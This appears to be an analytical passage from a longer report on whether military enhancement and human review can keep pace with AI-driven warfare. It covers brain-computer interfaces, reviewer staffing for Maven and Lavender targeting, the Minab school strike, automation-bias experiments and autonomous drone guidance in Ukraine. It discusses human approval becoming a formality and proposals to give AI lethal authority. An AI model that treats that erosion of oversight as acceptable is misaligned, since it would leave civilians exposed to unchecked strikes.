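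The best brain-computer interfaces tested on people are now nearly as fast as a computer mouse. Engineers measure their speed in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) reports 8 bits per second for a cursor controlled through an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, against a benchmark of 10 for a mouse. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Ming, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar speed without surgery. Volunteers looked at a screen of 40 patches, each flickering at its own rate and containing up to five points to look at. The visual part of the brain responds in time with the flicker a person is watching, so a cap of electrodes could reveal which point the volunteer was looking at. Ten volunteers averaged 473 bits per minute, or about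 8 per second, compared with a 2018 record of 325 per minute. They did this in a laboratory with their chins on a rest. A soldier would also have to keep looking at the flickering screen and could not watch anything else.

Implants that decode attempted speech are somewhat slower than a good typist. The best figure in *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) is an average of 78 words a minute. Casey Harrell, who has the nerve disease ALS, averaged about 56 words a minute over nearly two years of daily life. These implants transform communication for people who cannot speak, but they would slow down a healthy soldier with a radio.

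| Channel | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Expert typist, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Computer mouse | 10 |
| Professional player of the game StarCraft | 10 |
| Neuralink cursor | 8 |
| Scalp electrodes and flickering screen | 8 |
| Speech implant, 78 words a minute | 6.5 |

The figures for text are based on five characters per word and one bit per character, and they are not exactly equivalent to the figures for cursors. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* also credits an implant from the American company Paradromics with more than 200 bits per second. The company obtained that result by playing tones to sheep, so the result shows how much the electrodes can pick up, not how fast a person can choose.

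### What China is doing

China has some of the best researchers in this field. Ming and colleagues work at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among other places. Their experiment was civilian, but Davis and colleagues argue that under China's policy of civil-military fusion, officials quickly assess such advances for military use. Davis and colleagues cite reports that the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and other institutes have worked on gene editing, brain interfaces and monitoring soldiers' brain activity, and suggest that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030.

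The public evidence for that forecast is thin. Much of it consists of reports about what institutes are pursuing, and there are no published results on how enhanced Chinese soldiers perform. To show that China is ready to cross ethical lines, Davis and colleagues cite, as their best-known example, the scientist who edited the genes of human embryos in 2018. He was not working on soldiers, and the Chinese government condemned him. Davis and colleagues are also arguing for more American spending, which gives them a reason to stress the threat. Emanuel and colleagues warned in 2019 that Americans generally assume their adversaries are more willing to adopt such technologies, and that nobody had verified this.

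Russia appears to be further behind. Davis and colleagues describe Russian research into stimulation and stress, and a tradition of using drugs in military medicine, but they think a weak economy and a declining science base make breakthroughs unlikely.

### Why faster interfaces may not mean faster thought

The mouse, the typist and the StarCraft player all reach about 10 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that this is not a coincidence. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. A typist who produces two five-character words a second works at 10 bits per second, because each character carries about one bit. Characters carry so little information because English is predictable, and the same typist slows down sharply when copying random letters.

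Finger speed might be the limit, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits of information. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second, and took roughly as long to solve it. If the hands were the bottleneck, solving should have taken far longer than studying.

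The eye, by contrast, can take in more than a billion bits per second. Almost all of that information is lost before it affects behaviour. Zheng and Meister do not claim to know why, but they suspect it has to do with people pursuing only one line of thought at a time. Musk has said he wants a high-bandwidth link with AI because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate over such a link at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

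Their own table gives higher rates for reading (28 to 45 bits per second), recognising objects (30 to 50) and speech (39). Part of the spread comes from what researchers count. Speech carries about 39 bits per second counted by its sounds but about 13 counted by its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). The estimate of "about 10" could therefore be off by a factor of three or more. Even 50 bits per second would be a tiny fraction of what a computer handles.

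Another objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, which is developing implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂10 × 10), assuming 14 groups of joints that each have only ten positions and are updated ten times a second. The true figure is lower, because the calculation treats every joint as independent and a walking person's joints move together. The objection is still fair for bodily movement, and it suggests that an interface might one day help a pilot balance an awkward aircraft. But it has little to do with deciding whether to attack, and Sauerbrei found the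 argument behind the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that a good enough interface could tap. Jiang thinks large gains are unlikely because the brain evolved to control a body at the body's pace. More electrodes would reduce errors and shorten the delay between intention and action, but the next intention would take just as long to form. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around the limit. Nobody has yet tested this on a person with a truly high-capacity implant.

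### What an implant saves in a reaction

Before a soldier can react to a complex image, the brain needs up to 100 milliseconds to process it, according to *Artificial Stupidity*. The brain then has to choose a response and signal the muscles to move a hand or foot. A brain-computer interface can cut out only the steps that come after the brain has begun to prepare the movement.

One paralysed man has used an implant to brake a simulated car faster than most able-bodied people. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) compared him with 20 people who clicked a mouse. He attempted to click with a finger he could not move, and software detected the attempt. When a target appeared on a blank screen, he responded in 137 milliseconds on average and the others in 165. When an obstacle appeared in front of the simulated car, he took 290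 milliseconds and they took 370. Ford and the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech helped to fund the project.

The saving was thus 28 milliseconds in one test and 80 in the other. In the simpler test he also made more false or premature clicks than the mouse users, so his specificity score was lower, at 73% against their 88%. The quickest mouse user in each test was slightly faster than he was, so the implant put him among the best able-bodied users but not ahead of them.

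He also drove a real car in Michigan remotely while he was in California, at no more than 4 miles an hour. The delay between his intention and the movement he saw on the video averaged 750 milliseconds on an obstacle course and 1,333 milliseconds in a mock town. The connection added at least nine times as much delay as the implant had saved him when braking. Soldiers who control drones from a distance would have the same problem.

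Fast, low flight offers a better case for the technology. In *The Brain Is Faster than the Hand in Split-Second Intentions*, Callan, Terzibas and colleagues (2016) had seven people, five of them glider pilots, fly a simulated F-22 through the Grand Canyon while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Now and then the simulator jolted the nose down. The participants pulled the stick back after 425 milliseconds, but software analysing the recordings afterwards could detect the intention at 353 milliseconds, 72 milliseconds sooner. At 1,135 km/h, the aircraft travels 23 metres in that time. Each run started about 30 metres above the ground, so responding that much sooner might save a life. But the software distinguished flights with a jolt from flights without one only 73% of the time, and the scanner is too big to fit in a cockpit.

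In most emergencies, physical movement accounts for a small part of the delay in responding. *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving* found that ten drivers took an average of 763 milliseconds to brake after the car in front did, and cites earlier studies with figures between 665 and 834 milliseconds. The drivers had to notice the brake lights and decide to stop before moving a foot.

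Having more options slows people further. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes Hick's law, a finding from 1952 that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices:

*T* = *a* + *b* × log₂*n*,

where *n* is the number of equally likely options, *a* is the fixed time for seeing and moving, and *b* is the time needed for each bit. Zheng and Meister put such experiments at about 5 bits per second, which makes *b* about 0.2 seconds. Going from two options to eight therefore adds 0.4 seconds, five times what the implant saved at the brake.

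### Twelve seconds with a drone

Suppose one crew notices an attack drone 500 metres away, flying at 150 km/h, and another detects a missile 20 km away, flying at Mach 3 (three times the speed of sound).

| | Drone | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 42 m/s | about 1,020 m/s |
| Time until it arrives | 12 s | about 20 s |
| Distance it covers in 0.1 s | 4 m | about 100 m |
| Share of the time that 0.1 s represents | 0.8% | 0.5% |

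If the gun also needs the last four seconds before the drone arrives to aim, fire and hit, the operator has eight seconds left. Pressing the button takes about 0.4 seconds, and an implant might reduce that to 0.3. The operator has the other 7.6 seconds to work out whether the object is a drone or a bird, whether it belongs to their own side, and what the rounds will hit if they miss. A program that halved that time would save 3.8 seconds, nearly forty times as much as the implant.

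The operator only has to answer yes or no, which is at most one bit of information, so entering the answer hardly slows the decision. Understanding what is being approved takes longer. At 160 words a minute, the pace recommended for an instructional talk, the operator could hear 32 words in the twelve seconds, about the length of one short radio report.

A gain of a tenth of a second would be a tenth of the available time only if one second remained. By then the drone is 42 metres away and the missile about a kilometre away, and nobody has time to weigh up whether to fire. Automatic guns such as the Phalanx are built for that situation. Earlier warning helps much more than faster reactions, because spotting the same drone at 1,000 metres would give the crew another twelve seconds.

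A tired operator may miss the first warning and lose several seconds. A stimulant that prevents this lapse could help more than an implant that speeds up every click.

### Does an enhanced soldier still decide?

An interface gains time by acting on an intention before the body does. Jiang points out that the brain prepares many actions it never carries out, and argues that a decoded signal counts as a person's own expression only after the person has selected and confirmed it. A weapon that fired at the first sign of preparation would save the tenth of a second by removing the soldier's last chance to hold back. Waiting for confirmation would lose some or all of that time. The paralysed driver's false clicks were harmless, but someone would have to answer for a shot that the soldier had prepared and perhaps never meant to take.

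Enhanced perception raises a similar problem at the start of the decision. If a headset outlines armed men in red and dims everyone else, the wearer still aims, fires and formally decides. But the software has already done much of the sorting, and the wearer may not know what it left out. Filtering alone does not end human judgement, since ordinary binoculars also restrict what a soldier sees. That judgement depends on whether the soldier can switch the overlay off, look at the plain scene and still have time to act. In the drone example, the soldier might have time to do this only once.

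An enemy can also attack a filter. Giordano and DiEuliis warn that an adversary could falsify the data from body sensors or use their transmissions to track the wearer. Herr argued for keeping people near autonomous weapons because they might notice when an enemy had corrupted the machine. A soldier who sees the battlefield only through a corrupted headset is much less likely to notice.

Soldiers follow orders and depend on superiors for promotion, so they may not be free to refuse an implant. Giordano and DiEuliis also ask whether soldiers can reverse an enhancement, and what happens to them when they leave the service. Zheng and Meister report that surgeons placed electrodes in the eyes of blind patients to restore their sight. All of the patients remain legally blind, and the main companies have gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A healthy soldier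 would take the same kind of risk just to save a few hundredths of a second. Davis and colleagues want the United States and its allies to ban enhancement without consent and to design systems that a soldier can reverse.

### A short bridge

Enhancement can raise human performance for a time, but the measured gains are small. Drugs restore alertness, and interfaces have so far brought paralysed people roughly up to the speed of able-bodied people. If machines keep improving, changes to soldiers' bodies will not let them keep up for long in tasks that depend on speed. Zheng and Meister expect that once the last human driver retires, engineers will rebuild roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and people will need to keep off them. Missile defence is already close to being too fast for people to take part.

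Faster reactions don't help with decisions that take hours. Staff officers who spend three or four days preparing an air tasking order would benefit more from sleep. Enhancement is therefore of little use in predicting who will command. Helping people keep up with autonomous combat depends mostly on decision-support software, which can save seconds or hours of work, while an implant saves hundredths of a second. People then take part in the decision only to the extent that they have time to check what the software proposes.

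## Can people review attacks at the pace machines propose them?

The Pentagon usually answers worries about military AI by saying that a human is always responsible for the use of force. Hill and Gerras (2024), who both teach at the US Army War College, expect that person's approval to become a formality in a high-intensity war. They compare the approving officer to Lucy in the American sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who takes a job wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she starts hiding unwrapped chocolates in her hat and blouse, and the supervisor, who sees none left unwrapped, orders the belt to run faster.

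### How approval could become a formality

Hill and Gerras expect the problem to start with rising demand for decisions. As forces add sensors and large numbers of autonomous vehicles and weapons, and network them together, each decision becomes more complicated and more urgent. Officers also lose control over when they must decide. Decisions then queue up, and because later ones depend on earlier ones, each delay makes the next decision more out of date.

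An overloaded officer could ask for help, but Hill and Gerras think everyone else will be overloaded too. Giving up goes against military culture, so the officer is left to improvise. One officer might bundle decisions, approving forty strikes as one package without knowing much about any of them. Another might simply accept what the machine recommends. A third might change the software's settings without permission, by lowering the priority of some decisions, asking for shorter summaries or letting the program handle more cases alone. In each case a human is formally in the loop, but the machine makes most of the decisions.

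These shortcuts are dangerous partly because they seem to work. They shrink the queue, so they become routine, and senior commanders think the system is keeping up. Hill and Gerras use the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small deviations can combine into disasters when the parts of a complex system depend closely on one another.

Their account is plausible, but it is a prediction based on psychology, and its only evidence from war is two quotations from Israeli officers. It also assumes that no more reviewers will be added and that nobody can slow the rate at which machines propose attacks. Whether that is true depends on how many reviewers a force would need and how long each decision can wait.

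### How many reviewers would it take?

If *n* decisions arrive during a period *T*, and each takes a time *t* to review, the minimum number of reviewers working without pause is

*N* = *n* × *t* / *T*.

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for 20 minutes each would keep about 14 people working around the clock, or 42 people in three eight-hour shifts. But targets come in bursts, and reviewers who are always busy can never catch up. Keeping them busy only 70% of the time would take 20 people at once, or 60 in all. Twenty minutes may be too short for a difficult target. At two hours each, the job would take about 83 people at once, or 250 over three shifts, even if they were always busy.

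These are small numbers for a large military, and far smaller than the number of staff already saved by the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Even two-hour reviews of 1,000 targets a day would take about an eighth as many people as Maven saved.

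If 1,000 decisions had to be made within one minute, at 20 seconds each, it would take about 333 people making three decisions apiece. A headquarters could arrange this in theory, but it would have to keep that many trained people waiting for that minute and divide the targets among them instantly.

Adding reviewers helps only if each review can be finished in the time available for the decision. If a missile is six seconds from a ship and a review takes twenty, no review will finish in time, however many reviewers there are.

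| Situation | Time available for each decision | Time for one review | Reviewers needed at once | What dropping review would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fixed targets in a day | Up to a day | 20 minutes | 14 | A staffing choice |
| 1,000 decisions in one minute | Up to a minute | 20 seconds | 333 | Avoidable on paper, rarely in practice |
| A missile six seconds from a ship | 6 seconds | 20 seconds | No number is enough | Forced |

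Reviewers also need to check only the targets that will be attacked, not every target the software proposes. A program can list 100,000 buildings overnight, but no air force can bomb them all the next day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Reviewing each strike for 20 minutes would take 4,500 hours, or about two weeks for a staff of 42. Reviewers could find it harder to keep up with a force that has hundreds of thousands of cheap drones, because it could attack far more targets in a day.

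### Lavender: twenty seconds for each target

Lavender is an Israeli program that reportedly searches surveillance data on people in Gaza and marks suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. One of them, whom Hill and Gerras quote, spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another complained that 36,000 more targets were always waiting.

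Abraham reported that officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was a man. He also reported that the army had checked several hundred sample cases by hand and found the program wrong in about 10% of them. The Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

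Kahn and colleagues also doubt that operators had only seconds to decide, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They think Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The officer's own words are still compatible with this view, since he described how much time he spent and added that the method "saved a lot of time".

Spending only 20 seconds on each target also appears to have been a choice. The officer handled "dozens" of targets a day, and three dozen would have taken him 12 minutes at that rate. He could have given each of them ten minutes and finished in six hours, if he had no other duties. Fifty reviewers working eight hours a day could have checked 36,000 names in the queue in a month, spending 20 minutes on each.

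If a force wants to strike a man when he comes home, someone has to confirm quickly that he is there and see who is with him. But analysts can spend days beforehand studying whether he is a militant at all. If the reported 10% error rate held for the whole queue of 36,000 people, 3,600 would have been on it by mistake, and a 20-second check that they were male would have removed few of them. On this evidence, Lavender supports Hill and Gerras's prediction that officers will defer to the machine, but not their claim that the speed of war leaves no alternative.

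### A thousand targets in a day, and a school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven combined satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classified possible targets and recommended weapons. Within Maven, Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for striking them. Reports differ on how many targets the software proposed. Military Times mentions hundreds of coordinates, while The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

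That morning, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts are higher. By June the US government had not formally admitted causing the deaths, though it had said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

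The building had once been part of that base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website. According to The Decoder, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not connected to the official target database. The database still listed the building as military when the war began.

How much AI contributed to the mistake is harder to establish. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* presents the case that AI contributed little. Former military officials said a base like this would have been on a list that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had built over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would also have reviewed the list in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

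Later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry describe a larger role for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report in which officials blamed old intelligence, cuts to staff who work to protect civilians, and an order for an overwhelming opening assault that left less time to check targets. They also thought some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

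CNN's sources described a more deliberate failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings that the intelligence was old and needed checking, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

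The accounts may all be true, because different people could have made different mistakes. A junior officer may have trusted Maven too much, assuming it would catch an old file, while a general may have ignored its warnings when approving a batch of files.

Nobody outside the inquiry can yet settle which mistake mattered more. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, maintains that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision at Minab. According to Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, one US senator said there was "no reason to believe" AI had been involved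 in targeting in Iran at all, though she wanted confirmation. Published accounts of how the military used Maven make it very unlikely that AI played no part in targeting across the campaign, but whether it played a part in targeting the school is still unknown.

Speed did not force the mistake. The school had stood behind its own wall for a decade and Washington chose the date of the attack, so planners had time to check the site. If all 1,000 first-day targets had been fixed sites already on the list, two people working eight hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on each within three weeks. Twenty minutes might have been enough at Minab, since one recent satellite image showed a playground. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues similarly that the strike was not a blameless mistake, because the laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission found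 reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

One bad strike does not show whether AI makes targeting better or worse, because armies also bombed the wrong buildings before they had it. Supporters of Maven argue that it makes strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the US military introduced it. This counts against the supporters' claim, but it does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

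### How often do people accept a wrong answer?

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An officer at Minab who waited for Maven to flag an old file would have made the second kind of error.

The best-known military example of the first kind predates modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March the system misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and both airmen died. On 2 April it classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the software that tracks aircraft and tells friend from foe, and partly to an organisation that used the automatic settings by default. More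 reviewers might not have saved the three men, because the crews had little time and a second officer without an independent source of information would have seen the same wrong label.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct information from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

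Horowitz and Kahn measured both tendencies in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.

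In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received a recommendation supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. In the other rounds, the participant received no advice. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more likely to trust AI too much. The sample contained few experts, though, as only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

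In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer for themselves.

| | Civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
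| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, counting only rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 15.0 to 21.3% | 4.4 to 12.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it had not (4.6%). Testing made little difference to how often the civilians changed theirs.

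Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the same rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The study's design should have produced about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice among the civilians, and the analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include people who agreed with the advice from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

Training is a likely explanation for the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, although the adjusted estimates account for that. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today.

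The results count somewhat against Hill and Gerras, because they show that people given ten seconds or less can still reject most bad advice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. At the cadets' rate, about four of the 50 would get through, compared with nine at the civilians' rate and all 50 if the reviewer approved everything. But the task was unusually favourable to the reviewer. The evidence was visible, whereas nobody could have spotted the school at Minab by looking at an old photograph for ten seconds. There were also only ten aircraft, and participants had to form their own opinion before they saw the machine's recommendation. An officer checking Maven's list typically sees the recommendation first.

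The experiment also did not test whether people overlook a danger when the machine gives no warning. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. As targeting programs improve, they could therefore make fewer mistakes, but human reviewers could catch a smaller share of them.

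### Which remedies would have helped?

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that a person in the loop can create a false sense of security. In some tasks, human intervention adds danger. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably. Kahn recommends testing the people and the software together, training users, and writing procedures that take bias into account. These measures are sensible, and the West Point results offer some support for training. But the measures would have done little at Minab if commanders were determined to ignore the warnings.

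Hiring more reviewers would help wherever the target can wait. A headquarters could also limit its strikes to the number its current staff can review. Five reviewers on duty at all times can spend 20 minutes on each of 360 targets a day, so the limit would be 360 strikes a day until the headquarters finds more staff. A commander might refuse because this would slow an offensive, but would then be openly choosing speed over review. Such a limit makes less sense for a force under missile attack, because it cannot choose how many missiles arrive.

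Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, as participants did in the aircraft experiment. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that the best designs make users verify the output independently. This takes longer, but it would show whether reviewers were adding anything. Putting known false targets in the queue, as airports put images of weapons in baggage scans, would also show this. Lavender's reviewers, who spent 20 seconds on each name, would probably have failed such a test. An officer who approved most of the false targets would need retraining or more time.

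The US military has responded to Minab by using more AI. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its rules for updating old files.

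Software suits this job because it can compare a thousand files with recent images and school websites without tiring. It could plausibly have caught the mistake at Minab. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, and a second check adds little if it relies on the same bad data as the first. Suppose an analyst and a program each miss one wrong target in ten. If their errors are independent, together they miss one in a hundred, but if both rely on the same old file, they could still miss one in ten. Language models may also accept other machines' output too readily. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis that put participants in a crisis like Petrov's, reports automation bias in language models as well as in people.

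Warnings also need to block an attack from proceeding, since people can ignore them. The operator on the Stark switched off the missile alarm because it distracted him, and CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the alerts before the Minab strike. The software could block an outdated target until a named officer had reviewed new evidence and signed off on it. A hurried commander could still order officers to sign, but there would be a record of who signed.

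Hudson proposes that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. The handling of Minab is a good argument for this rule. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. By July, Central Command had not released them and had let only a handful of officers see interviews that might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake. A US official said the delay was due to a need to examine failures that went back years. A pause would have come too late for the children at Minab, but it might have protected people near other buildings with outdated files. The rule would also strengthen human command, because someone would have to stop the operation and someone would have to answer for the result.

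Hill and Gerras go further, concluding from the bottleneck that militaries will probably end up giving AI the authority to make lethal decisions. In the last part of their series, they urge the United States to prepare through arms control and new ways of buying and integrating the technology. They add that an AI built to weigh the risk to people might choose more compassionately than a hurried officer. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned that an algorithm had selected a job applicant judged that applicant less capable of complex thought and emotion.

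People cannot approve each shot at a missile six seconds from a ship. When the targets are buildings or people named on a list, giving machines full authority to strike would end the wait for human review, but it would not correct the information used to choose the targets. An AI with that authority, working from the database that Central Command used in February, would have had the same reason to attack the school.

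## How much fighting already happens without a human choosing the target?

Officers who used Lavender and Maven could review a list of targets, even if they did so too briefly, but they have no such list when a drone picks its own target. Most of the evidence about such drones comes from the war in Ukraine, where officials credit drones with more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. The country's National Security and Defense Council, in *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*, attributes 60% of Russian losses to first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. It says Ukrainian factories can make more than 8 million of them a year. The Ukrainian government promotes its drone industry, so these figures may be too high, but drones are clearly among the main weapons of the war.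 A person still seems to choose the target in the great majority of drone attacks.

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that pilots often lose contact with a drone before it reaches its target. Some drones avoid the jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Others carry a computer that takes over for the last part of the flight, a feature soldiers call last-mile autonomy.

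NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, which the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes and dozens of military units already use. The pilot flew it with a control stick and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. His monitor flashed red when the drone locked on. He then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

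The drone's computer runs a neural network that learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. After the pilot marks a target, the software tracks it in the camera's images and corrects the drone's course. It can do this over the last 500 metres, which take 18 seconds at 100 km/h. If the driver of a targeted car got out with his hands up during those seconds, and jamming had cut the pilot's link to the drone, nobody could call off the attack.

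Distant targets are hard to recognise. A National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes less reliable when a target is only a few pixels wide (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). On a camera that spreads 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, a six-metre vehicle is about four pixels wide at 500 metres and about twenty at 100 metres. Better cameras help, but they are expensive for a weapon that is destroyed in use.

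A drone that chooses its own target can use the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows a pilot's choice. They differ in their software and in what the operator does before the attack. With ordinary last-mile autonomy, the software may point out a target, but the pilot picks it. One Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it before the pilot has noticed anything. In newer systems, the operator sends the drone to an area, and the software attacks an object that matches a learned category closely enough. With a lower threshold for a match, the software finds more targets but also makes more mistakes.

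Some control is also mixed: the operator guides the drone to the right area, and the drone searches on its own only if it loses contact. A specialist interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. People can limit this danger by restricting where the drone may look. Amir (September 2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target using a map drawn by a person.

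### How many strikes, and how many hits?

*Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) says that reliable counts do not exist and that AI-guided drones are a small percentage of all drones. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, a September 2026 announcement, Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no totals. If the overall number of successful strikes stayed about the same, AI guidance accounted for at most a tenth of them in January, because a tenfold rise from any larger share would exceed 100%. The ministry says that a human still decides to carry out each strike, so the increase mostly measures how often software does the final steering.

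The same announcement describes the best public test of how well these drones hit. Seven companies each had to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. They had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of passing is

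3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A drone that hits half the time therefore has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits three times in four has an 84% chance. Six passes out of seven is about what to expect from drones that hit three times in four, but with so few attempts, the true hit rate could be quite different. A real enemy would also hide the vehicle or shoot at the drone.

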